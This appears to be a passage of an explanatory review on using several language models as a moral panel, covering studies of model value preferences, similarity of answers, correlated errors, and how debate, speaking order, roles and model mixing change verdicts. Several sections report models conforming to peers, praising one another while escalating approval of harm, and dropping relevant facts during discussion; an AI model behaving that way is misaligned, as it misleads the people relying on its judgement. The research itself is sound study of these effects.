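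The models differ more when a user raises religion first. Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, wrote to 20 models as a lifelong follower of one faith who felt drawn to another. They covered all 182 ordered pairs of 14 outlooks, including atheism and agnosticism. A judge model rated each reply from 1 (strongly discourages the change) to 7 (strongly encourages it). Every model favoured some faiths over others.

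Some of these preferences were widespread. Six models chosen to represent the range all supported joining Catholicism more than leaving it, and nearly all models supported leaving Jehovah's Witnesses more than joining. Models were divided on Buddhism: Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured it, while GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek v3.1 and Qwen 3.6 Max disfavoured it. These preferences cancelled out across all 20 models, so the average alone made the models look neutral about Buddhism.

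The religions involved accounted for 30.2% of the variation in ratings, regardless of the model. Another 14.8% came from differences in how much models encouraged any change of faith. Anthropic's models tended to discourage changes, while the rest tended to encourage them. A further 21.1% came from differences in how models treated particular religions, which is what gives a mixed panel different religious leanings.

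Israelsen and colleagues suspect that post-training causes much of the difference between models, because they doubt that pretraining alone would produce such varied patterns. They also point out that a model's preference isn't necessarily a bias. A model might discourage someone from changing faiths because the new faith rarely accepts converts, or because joining it could strain the person's family.

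### Similar answers and similar ideas

Verdicts and ratings leave out most of what a panellist writes. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) compared whole answers to 100 open-ended requests from real users. They collected 50 answers to each request from each of 25 models and converted every answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then measured the similarity between pairs of embeddings, which is near 1 for texts with almost the same content and near 0 for unrelated texts.

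Answers from a single model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair, so changing the model made only a modest difference. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining models may not produce real diversity if their training overlaps. They suggest shared data and training on synthetic text as possible causes but didn't test either.

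Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues objected that the original study lacked a fair comparison (*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, September 2026). Jiang and colleagues had used pairs of answers to different requests as their baseline, and these have a similarity of only about 0.11. Two people answering the same question would easily exceed that. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20 and 32% of these pairs had a similarity above 0.8, depending on how the researchers sorted the answers into ideas.

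A moral panel would have the same problem. "The doctor may lie, because kindness matters more than honesty here" and "The doctor may not lie, because honesty matters more than kindness here" would probably get a high similarity score despite their opposite verdicts.

Part of the original finding still holds. In Jiang and colleagues' data, pairs of answers to the same request scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. The best-known example also shows real convergence. When asked for a metaphor about time, the 15 models that Schaeffer and colleagues tested used a river in 80% of their answers. In a set of answers from 43 of the original study's models, 90% used a river.

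However, time drew some of the least varied answers of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried. Nobody knows how often people would choose a river, an image that goes back to Heraclitus. The researchers asked a few people to find out, but suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

Another of Jiang and colleagues' measures suggests that models still differ somewhat in how they answer. On average, the 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight of the 25 models. They would all come from one model if each model wrote in a way entirely its own, and from about 22 if the models were interchangeable.

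### What shared mistakes can show

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, since two models can agree on a factual question simply because both are right. In one set of 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. Models from the same developer agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers.

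A panel of strong models may therefore share factual mistakes. If they all have the same false information about how a sedative affects dying patients, the Kantian and the utilitarian will both argue from it. Shared factual mistakes are much weaker evidence of shared values. People might also choose the same wrong answers, because some are more tempting than others, and two models that get the same date wrong may still disagree about euthanasia. Moral questions also have no answer key to show whether models that agree are right or share a mistake.

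Another test by Kim and colleagues comes closer to a value judgement. Twenty models rated how well job applicants suited various positions, and the researchers measured how far each rating departed from a human one. These departures correlated at about 0.65 between models of average accuracy from different companies. Part of this correlation comes from the method, because an unusual human rating shifts every model's departure in the same direction.

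### How many independent voices a panel has

Correlation of this size greatly reduces what a committee gains from adding voices. Suppose each of n voices gives a number for how acceptable the doctor's lie is, and the committee takes the average. If every voice's number has variance σ² and the average correlation between two voices is r, the variance of the committee's average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl(1+(n-1)\,r\bigr)$$

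With independent voices r is zero, and the variance is σ²/n. The correlated panel's average is therefore only as reliable as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,r}$$

independent voices. Five voices with a correlation of 0.6 count as 5/3.4, or about 1.5. Ten such voices count as 1.6, and even an unlimited number would count as less than 1.7. Finding less similar voices helps far more than adding similar ones, since five voices with a correlation of 0.2 count as 2.8.

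The formula assumes that the voices vary equally and that the committee gives them equal weight. The correlation it uses should count voices as dependent if they err together, but not if they agree because the answer is obvious. Nobody can measure this kind of correlation directly on moral questions.

Madur's results depend heavily on the choice of questions. For yes-or-no verdicts, Madur's measure of agreement, Krippendorff's alpha, behaves roughly like an average correlation. Over all 100 scenarios, alpha was 0.78, which would make the five models count as 1.2 voices, but any sensible panel might agree on many of those scenarios. On the 21 disputed scenarios, alpha was 0.08, which gives 3.8 voices, but Madur chose those scenarios because the models disagreed on them. The 60% from Kim and colleagues shouldn't be used in the formula because it is a rate of agreement, not a correlation.

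The result also applies only to averages and votes. When two voices always vote the same way, counting both adds little, but a committee can still learn from both if they give different reasons.

### Why a developer's model is not a tradition

Even if mixing base models produced five fully independent voices, it would be unclear whom they represented. A Kant scholar can correct a Kantian voice that misreads Kant, but when GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash disagree about the doctor, there is no text or community to check either model's outlook against. Their difference is a by-product of decisions about data, raters and products, and nobody planned it as a moral position.

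The theories that models claim to follow don't provide a distinct moral voice either. Madur had each model name the ethical theory behind every verdict. Gemini 3 Flash chose utilitarianism about 59% of the time. GPT-5.5, the most deontological of the five models, chose deontology only 41 to 45% of the time, too rarely to represent Kantian ethics well on a panel. These labels also changed more often than the verdicts did. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 reasoned before answering, its verdict changed in 1% of scenarios and its chosen theory in 9%.

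OpenAI's Model Spec is a weaker standard for judging a GPT voice than the Catechism is for judging a Catholic one. It is a guide to how an assistant should behave, and few ethics committees would want it represented. It also leaves hard cases unsettled. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues found that model judges faulted all five OpenAI models on 5.1% of the requests that divided those models most, compared with 1.1% of requests in general. They traced many such cases to principles that were ambiguous or contradicted each other. Religious texts contain contradictions too, but religions have interpreters who try to resolve them and believers who can object to the result.

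A developer's outlook can also change with every release. Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet belong to the same generation but disagreed strongly on 9,245 of the requests. Schaeffer and colleagues were testing 15 models, and providers withdrew two of them before the researchers had finished their checks. A designer who gave a seat to "the Gemini view" would have to find out what that view was each time Google replaced the model, and whether the new model held it as consistently as the old one, whereas the designer could still check a Kantian seat against Kant's books.

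## What moral discussion does to differences between models

Models from different developers start with somewhat different outlooks. If a committee lets them discuss the dying patient, their views may end up closer together. That would be welcome if one model had given the others a good reason to change, but worrying if they had changed only because others disagreed with them, which psychologists call conformity. A model may also change its answer just because someone asked it to think again.

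### Copies of one model

Copies of one model start with the same outlook, so if they shift consistently in one direction, something in the procedure must be causing it. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, tested for such a shift with GPT-4.1 and five open models. In the solo condition, a model wrote a private argument about a dilemma and rated the decision from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). In the group condition, two or three copies discussed the dilemma for six rounds, with the stated goal of reaching consensus. Each copy then gave a private argument and rating. A high rating usually meant approving of a harmful act because it benefited more people.

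The groups were more approving. The researchers measured the shift as a number β, where for every rating k

$$\text{odds}(\text{rating}>k \mid \text{group}) = e^{\beta}\times \text{odds}(\text{rating}>k \mid \text{solo})$$

Across all the dilemmas, β was 0.31. It was 0.59 for personal dilemmas, such as pushing someone to their death to save five others, and there was no significant shift for impersonal ones, such as flipping a switch. If a model rates a personal killing above 3 half the time on its own, a β of 0.59 means a model in a group will do so about 64% of the time.

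All six models shifted in the same direction but by different amounts, from 0.57 for GPT-4.1 (significant only in groups of three) to 1.65 for Gemma 3. Gemma 3 was already more permissive than GPT-4.1 about personal dilemmas when each answered alone, so discussion among copies seems to have moved the two models further apart.

In one published discussion, two copies of a model considered a dilemma in which an enemy doctor will perform fatal experiments on both of a parent's children unless the parent hands one over. The copies rated handing over a child at 2 and 3 in the first round, 4 and 5 in the second, and 6 by the end. Neither lowered its rating, although the first copy initially wrote that the choice felt morally reprehensible. Each praised the other's contribution, and they added excuses such as coercion and "moral resilience". In the private reflection, one copy raised its rating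 to 7, so the increase wasn't just politeness toward its partner.

Keshmirian and colleagues think the cause differs from the one in human groups, where a recent study found that people became more sensitive to consequences. They suggest that the models become either less sensitive to moral norms or more impartial between people. The evidence for impartiality is weak. They report an overall increase, but none of the six models individually became significantly more impartial, and three became significantly less so. Five of the six did become more willing to accept harm as a means to an end.

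The shift also didn't appear on every set of dilemmas. On one that contrasted harmful acts with harmful omissions, Qwen2.5 became less accepting of the acts in groups, and GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3 became less accepting of the omissions. "More utilitarian" is therefore too broad a description of the groups, which mainly became more tolerant of direct personal harm.

The experiment doesn't show that the copies influenced each other, because the solo model answered once while each group member wrote six more times. A fairer comparison would let a single copy reconsider six times. This control matters because Jang, Min and colleagues found that role-prompted voices reached nearly the same positions whether or not they saw their peers' responses.

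### Three models and a thousand disputes

*Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* paired models from different developers (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash) to debate the 1,000 disputes from early 2025 Reddit posts that divided commenters most. A model could blame the poster, the other party, both or neither, or say that it needed more information. Both models answered at the same time, read each other's verdict and explanation, and answered again, for up to four rounds. Their instructions prioritized finding the correct verdict over reaching consensus.

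Before any discussion, GPT cleared the author and blamed the other party in 79 to 85% of disputes, Claude in about 55% and Gemini in about 51%. Gemini blamed the author alone in about a third of disputes, while GPT did so in about 4%.

| | Claude and GPT | Claude and Gemini | GPT and Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed in the first round | 66.1% | 53.0% | 53.6% |
| Still disagreed after four rounds | 9.4% | 11.5% | 17.4% |
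| Claude changed its verdict | 28.2% | 34.1% | – |
| GPT changed its verdict | 3.1% | – | 0.6% |
| Gemini changed its verdict | – | 33.3% | 41.2% |

Discussion left only about a quarter to three-eighths of the models' initial disagreements unresolved, depending on the pair. GPT's view usually prevailed, and in its debates with both other models, the final verdicts were distributed much like GPT's initial ones. When Gemini changed its verdict in debates with GPT, it most often went from blaming the author to clearing them. Claude and Gemini gave way to each other about equally often, but their final verdicts blamed the author or both sides at rates closer to Claude's initial ones.

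This doesn't mean that GPT had the best arguments, because a model that never changes its verdict wins every two-way debate that ends in agreement. Changing a verdict doesn't always bring agreement, either. Llama 3.1 8B, which the researchers tested later, changed its verdict more often than any other model (45%) but failed to reach agreement in 28 to 31% of its debates.

Some of the difference between models disappeared before any discussion. When the researchers asked each model for a verdict outside a debate, GPT cleared the author in about 76% of disputes and Gemini in about 27%, a gap of roughly 50 points. In the first round of their debate, before either had seen the other's answer, the gap was 34 points. Most of the change came from Gemini, whose first verdict in a debate matched its solo verdict only 53 to 54% of the time. Something in the debate instructions evidently changed Gemini's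 verdicts, but the two prompts differed in several ways, so the cause may not have been the prospect of a debate.

### When models speak in turn

The researchers also ran debates in which the models answered in turn, so the second speaker saw the first one's verdict and explanation before giving its own. When Claude spoke first and GPT second, they agreed in the first round nearly 90% of the time, compared with 66% when they answered simultaneously. Gemini also agreed with either partner about 90% of the time when it spoke second. But when GPT spoke first and Claude second, they agreed only 40% of the time, less often than when they answered simultaneously, so Claude was evidently not deferring to GPT.

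To separate the influences on a verdict, the researchers gave each possible verdict v a score:

$$s_v=\theta_{mv}+\phi_{dv}+\alpha_m\,[v=\text{own last verdict}]+\gamma^{\text{prev}}_m\,n^{\text{prev}}_v+\gamma^{\text{within}}_m\,n^{\text{within}}_v$$

The probability of a verdict is proportional to e raised to its score. Here θ is model m's usual preference for the verdict, and φ is the effect of the particular dispute d. The bracket equals 1 if the model gave that verdict in the previous round and 0 otherwise, so α measures inertia. The two counts n record how often the verdict has come up in previous rounds and earlier in the current round, and the γ terms measure how strongly the model follows it. This table converts the two most important effects into multipliers on the odds of a verdict:

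| Model | Model gave this verdict last round | Another speaker gave it earlier this round |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.3 | 9.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.4 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.9 | 0.5 |

Suppose only two verdicts are plausible, and GPT and Claude would each clear the author about 20% of the time. If the previous speaker has just cleared the author, GPT does so 70% of the time, while Claude stays at about 20%.

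GPT was therefore the least likely of the three main models to change its verdict when they answered simultaneously, and the most likely to agree with an earlier speaker when they took turns. One explanation is that in the simultaneous format GPT commits to a verdict before it reads the others, whereas a second speaker has no earlier verdict of its own to keep. This would fit Jang, Min and colleagues' finding that a voice's own earlier statements keep it from changing position.

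Speaking order could also change the panel's overall verdicts. When all three models took turns, they reached agreement in nearly every dispute. When GPT spoke first and Claude third, the panel cleared the author in over 70% of disputes, but this effect disappeared when Claude spoke second.

### Reasons or conformity?

Those multipliers don't show whether a model followed another's verdict or the reasons for it, because it always saw both. To look for signs of persuasion, the researchers had a separate model pick out up to five values in each explanation, such as personal autonomy or empathy, and measured the overlap between the two debaters' lists. The overlap rose by 30 to 60% when an initial disagreement ended in consensus, but by only 6 to 17% when it didn't. Claude and Gemini often took up GPT's values of personal liberty after changing their verdicts.

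This would happen if models were persuaded, but also if a model adopted the other's verdict and then wrote the usual justification for it. After a change of mind, the overlap reached 0.42 to 0.45, close to its average of 0.42 to 0.48 across all the rounds in which the models agreed. The new agreements therefore look much like any other.

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separated the possible causes by testing five copies of GPT-4o on exam questions. Whenever the copies disagreed, each answered again under three parallel conditions: with no information about the others, with only the others' answers, and with the others' answers and reasoning.

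When copies had no information about the others, 37% of their answers changed. Of the answers that stayed the same, 29% changed to another copy's answer after the copy saw the others' answers alone, and another 15% changed only when it also saw their reasoning. Of these changes, 30% went from wrong to right and 34% from right to wrong, so they weren't reliably improvements.

This test would be easy to adapt to moral questions, but the percentages may be different. On an exam question, another copy's answer is some evidence of the truth, so following it can be sensible. GPT's answer that it is acceptable for the doctor to lie, given without reasons, is a much weaker reason for Claude to change its own. The rate of unprompted change varied from 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74% for Qwen3-Plus, so each model on a panel needs its own baseline.

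In *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026), two copies of a model with opposing personas discuss a choice for ten rounds. The researchers remove each stated decision before the other copy reads the response, so it sees only the arguments. This prevents the simplest kind of conformity, though a reader can usually guess a speaker's decision from its arguments.

Models also move a smaller share of the way toward the position a moral argument defends when that position is further from their own. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) had eight models rate 78 moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale, then showed each model an argument for a different rating. On average, the models moved 30 to 50% of the distance when that rating was one or two points away, but only 7 to 24% when it was four or more points away. Adjusting for the arguments' judged quality, length and tone hardly changed this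 pattern, so weaker arguments for distant positions can't explain it. The pattern largely disappeared in a smaller test with factual questions.

On a panel, a Kantian and a Catholic whose views are already close might therefore become hard to tell apart, while a Kantian and a utilitarian would remain distinct. Some of their resistance to each other's arguments would be unreasonable, since a good argument is still good when its conclusion is far from one's own view.

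### Whether newer models behave the same way

*Conformity, Inertia, and Value Alignment in Multi-Turn LLM Deliberation*, an earlier version of the everyday-dilemma debate study, appeared at a workshop in 2025. The later version adds DeepSeek and Llama models, but it describes its three main models as outdated and reports only one run of each experiment. Nobody seems to have repeated the debates with several developers' current models.

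The closest newer experiment is *The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which used 710 contested cases from the same Reddit forum, as well as news topics. Each group consisted of copies of a single model (GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 or Qwen 3.5), so the experiment didn't test discussion between different developers' models. Wan and colleagues gave every copy a starting position and some of the facts, then had the copies talk for three rounds. Their positions converged much more than people's do in online discussions and ended up close to the model's prior leaning.

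The discussions also lost information. Wan and colleagues identified the facts that could change someone's judgment and checked how many still appeared in the copies' statements. When every copy could read all the others, the share of these facts remaining after three rounds on the Reddit cases was 47% for GPT-4.1, 77% for Gemini 3 and 78% for Qwen 3.5. The missing facts may still have influenced the copies, but a committee that read only the last round wouldn't learn about them.

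### Loss of variety in creative debates

Using models from different developers doesn't prevent debate from reducing variety. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate*, ran debates among five small models from different families: Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Gemma and OLMo. The tasks were to propose scientific ideas and to solve practical problems with a few household objects. After two rounds of revision, a judge chose one answer. The researchers repeated each debate and measured how varied the chosen answers were, using the Vendi score:

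$$VS=\exp\Bigl(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Bigr)$$

The λ values are the eigenvalues of a table of similarities between the answers, each divided by the number of answers. The score works like an effective number of different answers. For five answers, it runs from 1 if they are identical to 5 if they have nothing in common.

| | Ideas: variety | Ideas: quality | Problems: variety | Problems: quality |
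|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge picks from independent answers | 3.41 | 79.2 | 2.89 | 78.8 |
| Ordinary debate | 3.29 | 85.6 | 2.63 | 84.1 |
| Debate with two changes | 3.91 | 84.3 | 3.08 | 84.2 |

Ordinary debate reduced the mixed group's variety by 4% and 9% but raised quality. The loss is small compared with the benefit of mixing models. Debates among copies of Qwen3-8B scored 2.47 and 1.48 for variety, far below the mixed group's scores after debate.

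Two changes more than restored the variety. Each model was assigned a fixed style of thinking (analytical, emotional, critical, analogical or practical), which the prompt repeated in every round. Each model also saw only the two answers least similar to its own, so the most common view had less chance to dominate. In tests with Qwen3-8B, variety was highest when models saw the two least similar answers, lower when they saw two at random, and lowest when they saw the two most similar. Models given professional roles such as lawyer or doctor lost their distinctness about as fast as copies with no role, which resembles the drift of prompted moral roles.

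Nguyen and colleagues argue that separate debates can produce different results only if the participants within each debate continue to differ from one another. That may be true of their tasks, but it isn't logically necessary, since five panels could each agree unanimously on a different answer.

These results are suggestive at best for moral questions. The Vendi score uses embeddings, so it can miss opposite verdicts. The thinking styles would also be a poor substitute for traditions, because an "emotional" Kantian would probably be a caricature. Choosing whose statements each voice reads seems more promising. A designer could have the Kantian always read the voice whose verdict and grounds differ most from its own. Wang and Koch's results suggest that the Kantian would then hold its position better, although it might learn less from the discussion.

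### Design choices that preserve disagreement

The evidence best supports collecting each model's first answer independently. Letting GPT see Claude's answer first raised their agreement from 66% to nearly 90%, and a committee that saw only the result could mistake this for two separate judgments. Because the debate instructions alone changed Gemini's verdicts, it would be safer to collect first answers before mentioning a debate. But a model that has already committed to an answer may then ignore good arguments, as GPT perhaps did.

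The evidence for not demanding consensus is more mixed. In the everyday-dilemma debates, telling the models that consensus mattered as much as correctness reduced unresolved disputes from 17.4% to 7.3% for GPT and Gemini and from 9.4% to 6.2% for Claude and GPT, but increased them slightly for Claude and Gemini. Telling the models to convince their opponent raised the figure for every pair, to between 15% and 24%. Leaving out all instructions about goals had no effect on how often models changed their verdicts. Most disagreements disappeared even when the prompt warned against agreeing for its own sake, so removing the demand for consensus won't preserve much disagreement by itself.

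The final voting procedure can also hide disagreement. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), agents representing different stakeholders in ethical dilemmas read a proposed compromise. None of the debates reached full consensus, because every agent asked for a different change. The researchers then merged the requests into one proposal that agents could only accept or reject, and 95% of the debates ended in unanimous acceptance. The new proposal met nearly all the requests, so accepting it may have been reasonable, but a committee that saw only the vote wouldn't know what each party had objected to.

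Recording dissent would solve that problem, but nobody seems to have tested whether a written minority opinion changes what the voices or the committee decide. The nearest evidence is about dissent during discussion. In another of Wang and Koch's experiments, a model gave its judgment, read arguments from three copies of itself with assigned positions, and judged again. The more capable models resisted a majority against them but gave way when all three copies disagreed. One became more confident in its original view when a single copy supported it.

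This suggests showing the voices at least one dissenting statement in every round. If the only other voice that opposes the doctor's lie changes sides, the moderator could keep showing its original argument to the Kantian, who would otherwise face a unanimous panel. Nguyen and colleagues similarly suggest keeping several different final answers in creative work instead of choosing one, but they haven't tested this.

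## Experiments that vary roles, temperature and base models side by side

Most of the experiments so far tested only one way of producing voices, and each used its own models and questions, so their results are hard to compare. A few studies vary several methods on the same questions. Nearly all of those questions have a correct answer, which makes the results easy to score but harder to apply to a moral panel.

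### One design, three kinds of variety

In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) ran the broadest direct comparison, to test whether debates between models work because the participants differ. They used 23 open models from eleven developers, nearly all with 35 billion parameters or fewer, because small models make enough mistakes for improvements to be measurable. In more than 5,500 runs, the models did arithmetic, solved school maths problems, answered academic and common-sense quizzes, and wrote biographies of computer scientists.

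In the basic debate, three participants answer, read each other's answers and revise twice, and a majority vote settles the result. That takes nine answers in all. Nine attempts usually beat one even if nobody talks, so each debate had a matched control in which the same model answered nine times independently and the most common answer won. These are the average scores of the 23 models:

| Task | One answer | Vote of nine | Debate | Debate with varied roles |
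|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 90.6 | 91.5 | 90.0 |
| School maths | 87.9 | 91.0 | 91.2 | 88.5 |
| Academic quiz | 69.9 | 76.8 | 76.5 | 75.2 |
| Common-sense quiz | 72.6 | 80.6 | 78.3 | 73.9 |
| Biographies | 54.6 | 64.6 | 55.6 | 51.8 |

Debate clearly beat a single answer on three tasks, but it never clearly beat the vote and did significantly worse on the common-sense quiz. The vote's large lead on biographies is partly an artefact, because the researchers pooled the claims from all nine drafts before scoring them.

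Debate also took 1.6 times as long as the vote and used 3.4 times as many tokens, because participants reread each other's answers in every round. The vote could have included about 30 answers with the number of tokens debate used.

A technical fault nearly made debate look worse than it was. Five models wrote such long chains of reasoning that the transcript filled their context windows (the amount of text a model can handle at once), and they returned empty answers. Debate trailed the vote by 1.84 points in the original runs, but by only 0.06 after the researchers enlarged the windows. Long speeches could cause the same problem in a moral debate, and readers might take an empty answer in the last round to mean that a voice had nothing to add.

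### Spreading the temperatures

Ferreira and colleagues compared majority votes over answers all sampled at temperature 1 with votes over answers sampled at temperatures from 0.5 to 1. The average score changed by less than half a point, whether the vote had 9, 15 or 21 answers. The temperature formula predicts roughly this result for a single choice, because temperature doesn't change which answer is most likely, and a majority vote mostly picks that answer.

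This test covered votes only. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, followed the effect of temperature through debates among ten copies of a small Qwen model. They measured agreement as the share of copies giving the most common answer:

| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Hard maths, temperature 0.4 | 58.4% | 83.5% |
| Hard maths, temperature 0.7 | 49.5% | 82.5% |
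| Hard academic quiz, temperature 0.4 | 87.2% | 90.1% |
| Hard academic quiz, temperature 0.7 | 84.1% | 87.2% |

On the maths problems, discussion removed nearly all the variety that the higher temperature had added. On the quiz, the gap between the two temperatures was small to begin with and stayed at about three points.

The study also had the copies reconsider their answers alone. On the quiz at temperature 0.4, agreement fell to 81.7% when they did this, but rose to 90.1% when they read one another's answers. Accuracy was 66.7% alone and 60.7% after reading the others' answers. Peers' answers therefore affected the results here, unlike in Jang, Min and colleagues' policy debates, where voices reached nearly the same positions with or without peers. One possible reason is that those voices had roles and the models often had strong leanings on the policies, whereas a small model unsure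 about a physics question has little to rely on except its peers' answers.

### Roles that cost accuracy

For the role experiments, Ferreira and colleagues wrote 50 unusual characters. They include a pirate captain and a Gothic novelist, but also a Kantian deontologist, an extreme utilitarian and a Taoist sage. To build teams, they needed a number for how different three roles are. They had each model convert every role description into an embedding and measured the similarity of each pair. If a, b and c are the three similarities in a team, its diversity is

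$$D = 1 + 2abc - a^2 - b^2 - c^2$$

D is the determinant of the table of similarities. It is 1 if all three similarities are 0, 0.5 if they are all 0.5, and 0.028 if they are all 0.9. For each model, the researchers ranked all 19,600 possible trios and tested eleven of them, from the most alike to the most varied.

Adding roles lowered accuracy whichever trio Ferreira and colleagues chose. Compared with debates without roles, the most similar trios lost 4.3 points on school maths, 4.2 on the academic quiz and 7.3 on the common-sense quiz. The most varied trios lost 2.7, 1.3 and 4.4 points. The researchers conclude that the roles themselves lower accuracy and that variety slightly reduces the loss. They suggest that playing a character uses up capacity a small model needs for the task. They also suggest that similar characters push all three participants toward the same mistakes, which a vote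 can't correct.

The first part of this explanation fits their finding that more capable models lost less. With Llama 4 Scout, the largest model, debates with varied roles even beat the matched vote on both quizzes. Some models' scores changed far more than the averages. In arithmetic debates, varied roles cut one Ministral model's score from 96 to 54 and raised Phi-4's from 66 to 93, so a designer can't assume that a role will lower every model's score by a few points.

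Greater variety among the roles didn't make the participants' first answers disagree more. Within each combination of model and task, the correlation between role variety and disagreement averaged −0.01. This is a concern for anyone who plans to choose panel members by how different their descriptions look. But the roles had little to disagree about on these tasks, since a Kantian and a Taoist have no reason to do arithmetic differently.

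### Mixed teams

The researchers also built 80 teams of three different models and compared each team's debate with a vote over nine answers from the same models. Debate scored 88.4 and the vote 89.4, a difference of 1.04 points before rounding. On a second set of problems, debate scored 0.93 points lower than the vote.

Yet mixed teams overturned a wrong initial majority 63.7% of the time, compared with 42.9% for teams made up of copies of one model. A lone dissenter in a mixed team may be a stronger model that knows the answer, whereas copies that share a mistake probably all find it plausible. Debate still didn't beat the vote, because participants also abandoned correct answers, about half as often as they corrected wrong ones. The vote also drew on nine independent answers, while debate started with three, so the vote would have had fewer wrong majorities.

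Debate did best against voting when the models were strong. Teams of three strong models scored 0.44 points higher by debating than by voting, while teams of one middling and two weak models scored 2.87 points lower. Teams of four different models scored about the same as their votes, though one version beat its vote by 2.8 points on the academic quiz.

Mixing models often helped without debate. In 19 combinations of team and task, weak or middling models that debated together scored at least ten points higher than their best member did alone. In those cases, the average gain was 13.5 points with debate and 16.4 points with voting without debate.

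### Why another study recommends mixing

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion about mixed debates. Most of the paper, later retitled *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate*, is sceptical of debate. Five debate methods, tested with four models on nine benchmarks, seldom beat one model that reasoned step by step. But the researchers also changed four of the methods to choose at random between GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B for each turn. Scores rose by 2.7 to 8.2% over the average of the two single-model debates, and the researchers recommend mixing models.

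Much of that gain depends on the average. Comparing the mixed debate with the better of the two single-model debates gives a different picture:

| Debate method | GPT-4o-mini alone | Llama alone | Mixed | Mixed minus average | Mixed minus better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society of Minds | 74.3 | 69.9 | 76.7 | +4.6 | +2.4 |
| Exchange-of-Thought | 73.4 | 66.5 | 75.7 | +5.8 | +2.3 |
| ChatEval | 74.8 | 69.6 | 75.1 | +2.9 | +0.3 |
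| AgentVerse | 75.7 | 68.4 | 74.0 | +2.0 | −1.7 |

Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *M3MAD-Bench*, reported mixing as a disappointment based on very similar numbers. They combined three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In ordinary debates on text questions, the mixed team scored 72.9, the same as the best team of copies, while the worst team of copies scored 63.6. The mixed team beat the midpoint between the best and worst teams of copies by 4.6 points, the same gain as in the Society of Minds row above. Someone who doesn't know which model is best for a task can reasonably treat this as a benefit, since mixing avoids the worst choice.

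Neither study compared its mixed debates with a vote by the same mix of models, the control that Ferreira and colleagues used. Zhang, Cui and colleagues did test votes over repeated answers from GPT-4o-mini alone. On the seven benchmarks where such a vote is possible, the vote averaged 80.4, about the same as the best debate between two models, which averaged 80.0.

This kind of reversal is common. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reviewed nine debate studies and found 123 comparisons in which communicating models beat a single answer. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the baseline was a set of repeated answers.

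Model strength may explain some of the remaining difference. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B are stronger than many of the models in Ferreira and colleagues' teams, and they are good at different things. In Society of Minds debates, GPT-4o-mini led by 18 points on competition maths and Llama led by 10 on a broad knowledge test. Combining two models with such different strengths can improve results more than combining two that fail on the same questions.

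All these results are compatible with the view that mixing models can help and that debating adds little to it. *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) offers some further support, reporting that a vote by three different models with 27 to 34 billion parameters scored 93.4% on medical questions, against 91.2% for five copies of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The mixed vote also won by about two points on two other tests, though the other two models might be better than Qwen at these questions.

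The random switching between models in Zhang, Cui and colleagues' method would be a serious drawback for a moral panel. A participant might speak through GPT-4o-mini in one round and Llama in the next, so a Kantian voice's outlook could change between speeches without any argument prompting the change.

### Role prompts against tuned community models

None of these studies tested fine-tuned voices. *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (Zhong, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) compared role prompts with the six tuned community models from *Modular Pluralism*, whose comments guide a main model's answer. For each health question, a DeepSeek model generated six characters, each with a name, a core value, an ethical theory, a right or duty, an emotion and a position such as patient or official. A small Qwen model then wrote a comment as each character, and these comments replaced those of the community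 models.

The researchers tested seven main models on VITAL, a collection of 13,601 value-laden health situations and 5,245 multiple-choice questions. These are the averages over the seven models:

| Measure | Unmodified model | Community models | Role prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant values covered (higher is better) | 26.9% | 20.3% | 29.9% |
| Accuracy for a stated value | 53.5% | 44.1% | 45.7% |
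| Accuracy for a group's opinions | 53.8% | 46.1% | 49.0% |
| Distance from real poll answers (lower is better) | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Distance from target answers to moral dilemmas (lower is better) | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Role prompts beat the community models on four of the five measures, by margins from under 2 points to nearly 10. The community models did better on moral dilemmas with all seven main models. On the two accuracy measures, an unmodified model usually did better than either method. But when the much larger DeepSeek-V3 wrote the comments, role prompts averaged 59.0% on group opinions, above the unmodified models.

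This is not a clean test of role prompts against fine-tuning, because the two sets of comments came from different underlying models and the community models were trained on political news and social media, not medical ethics.

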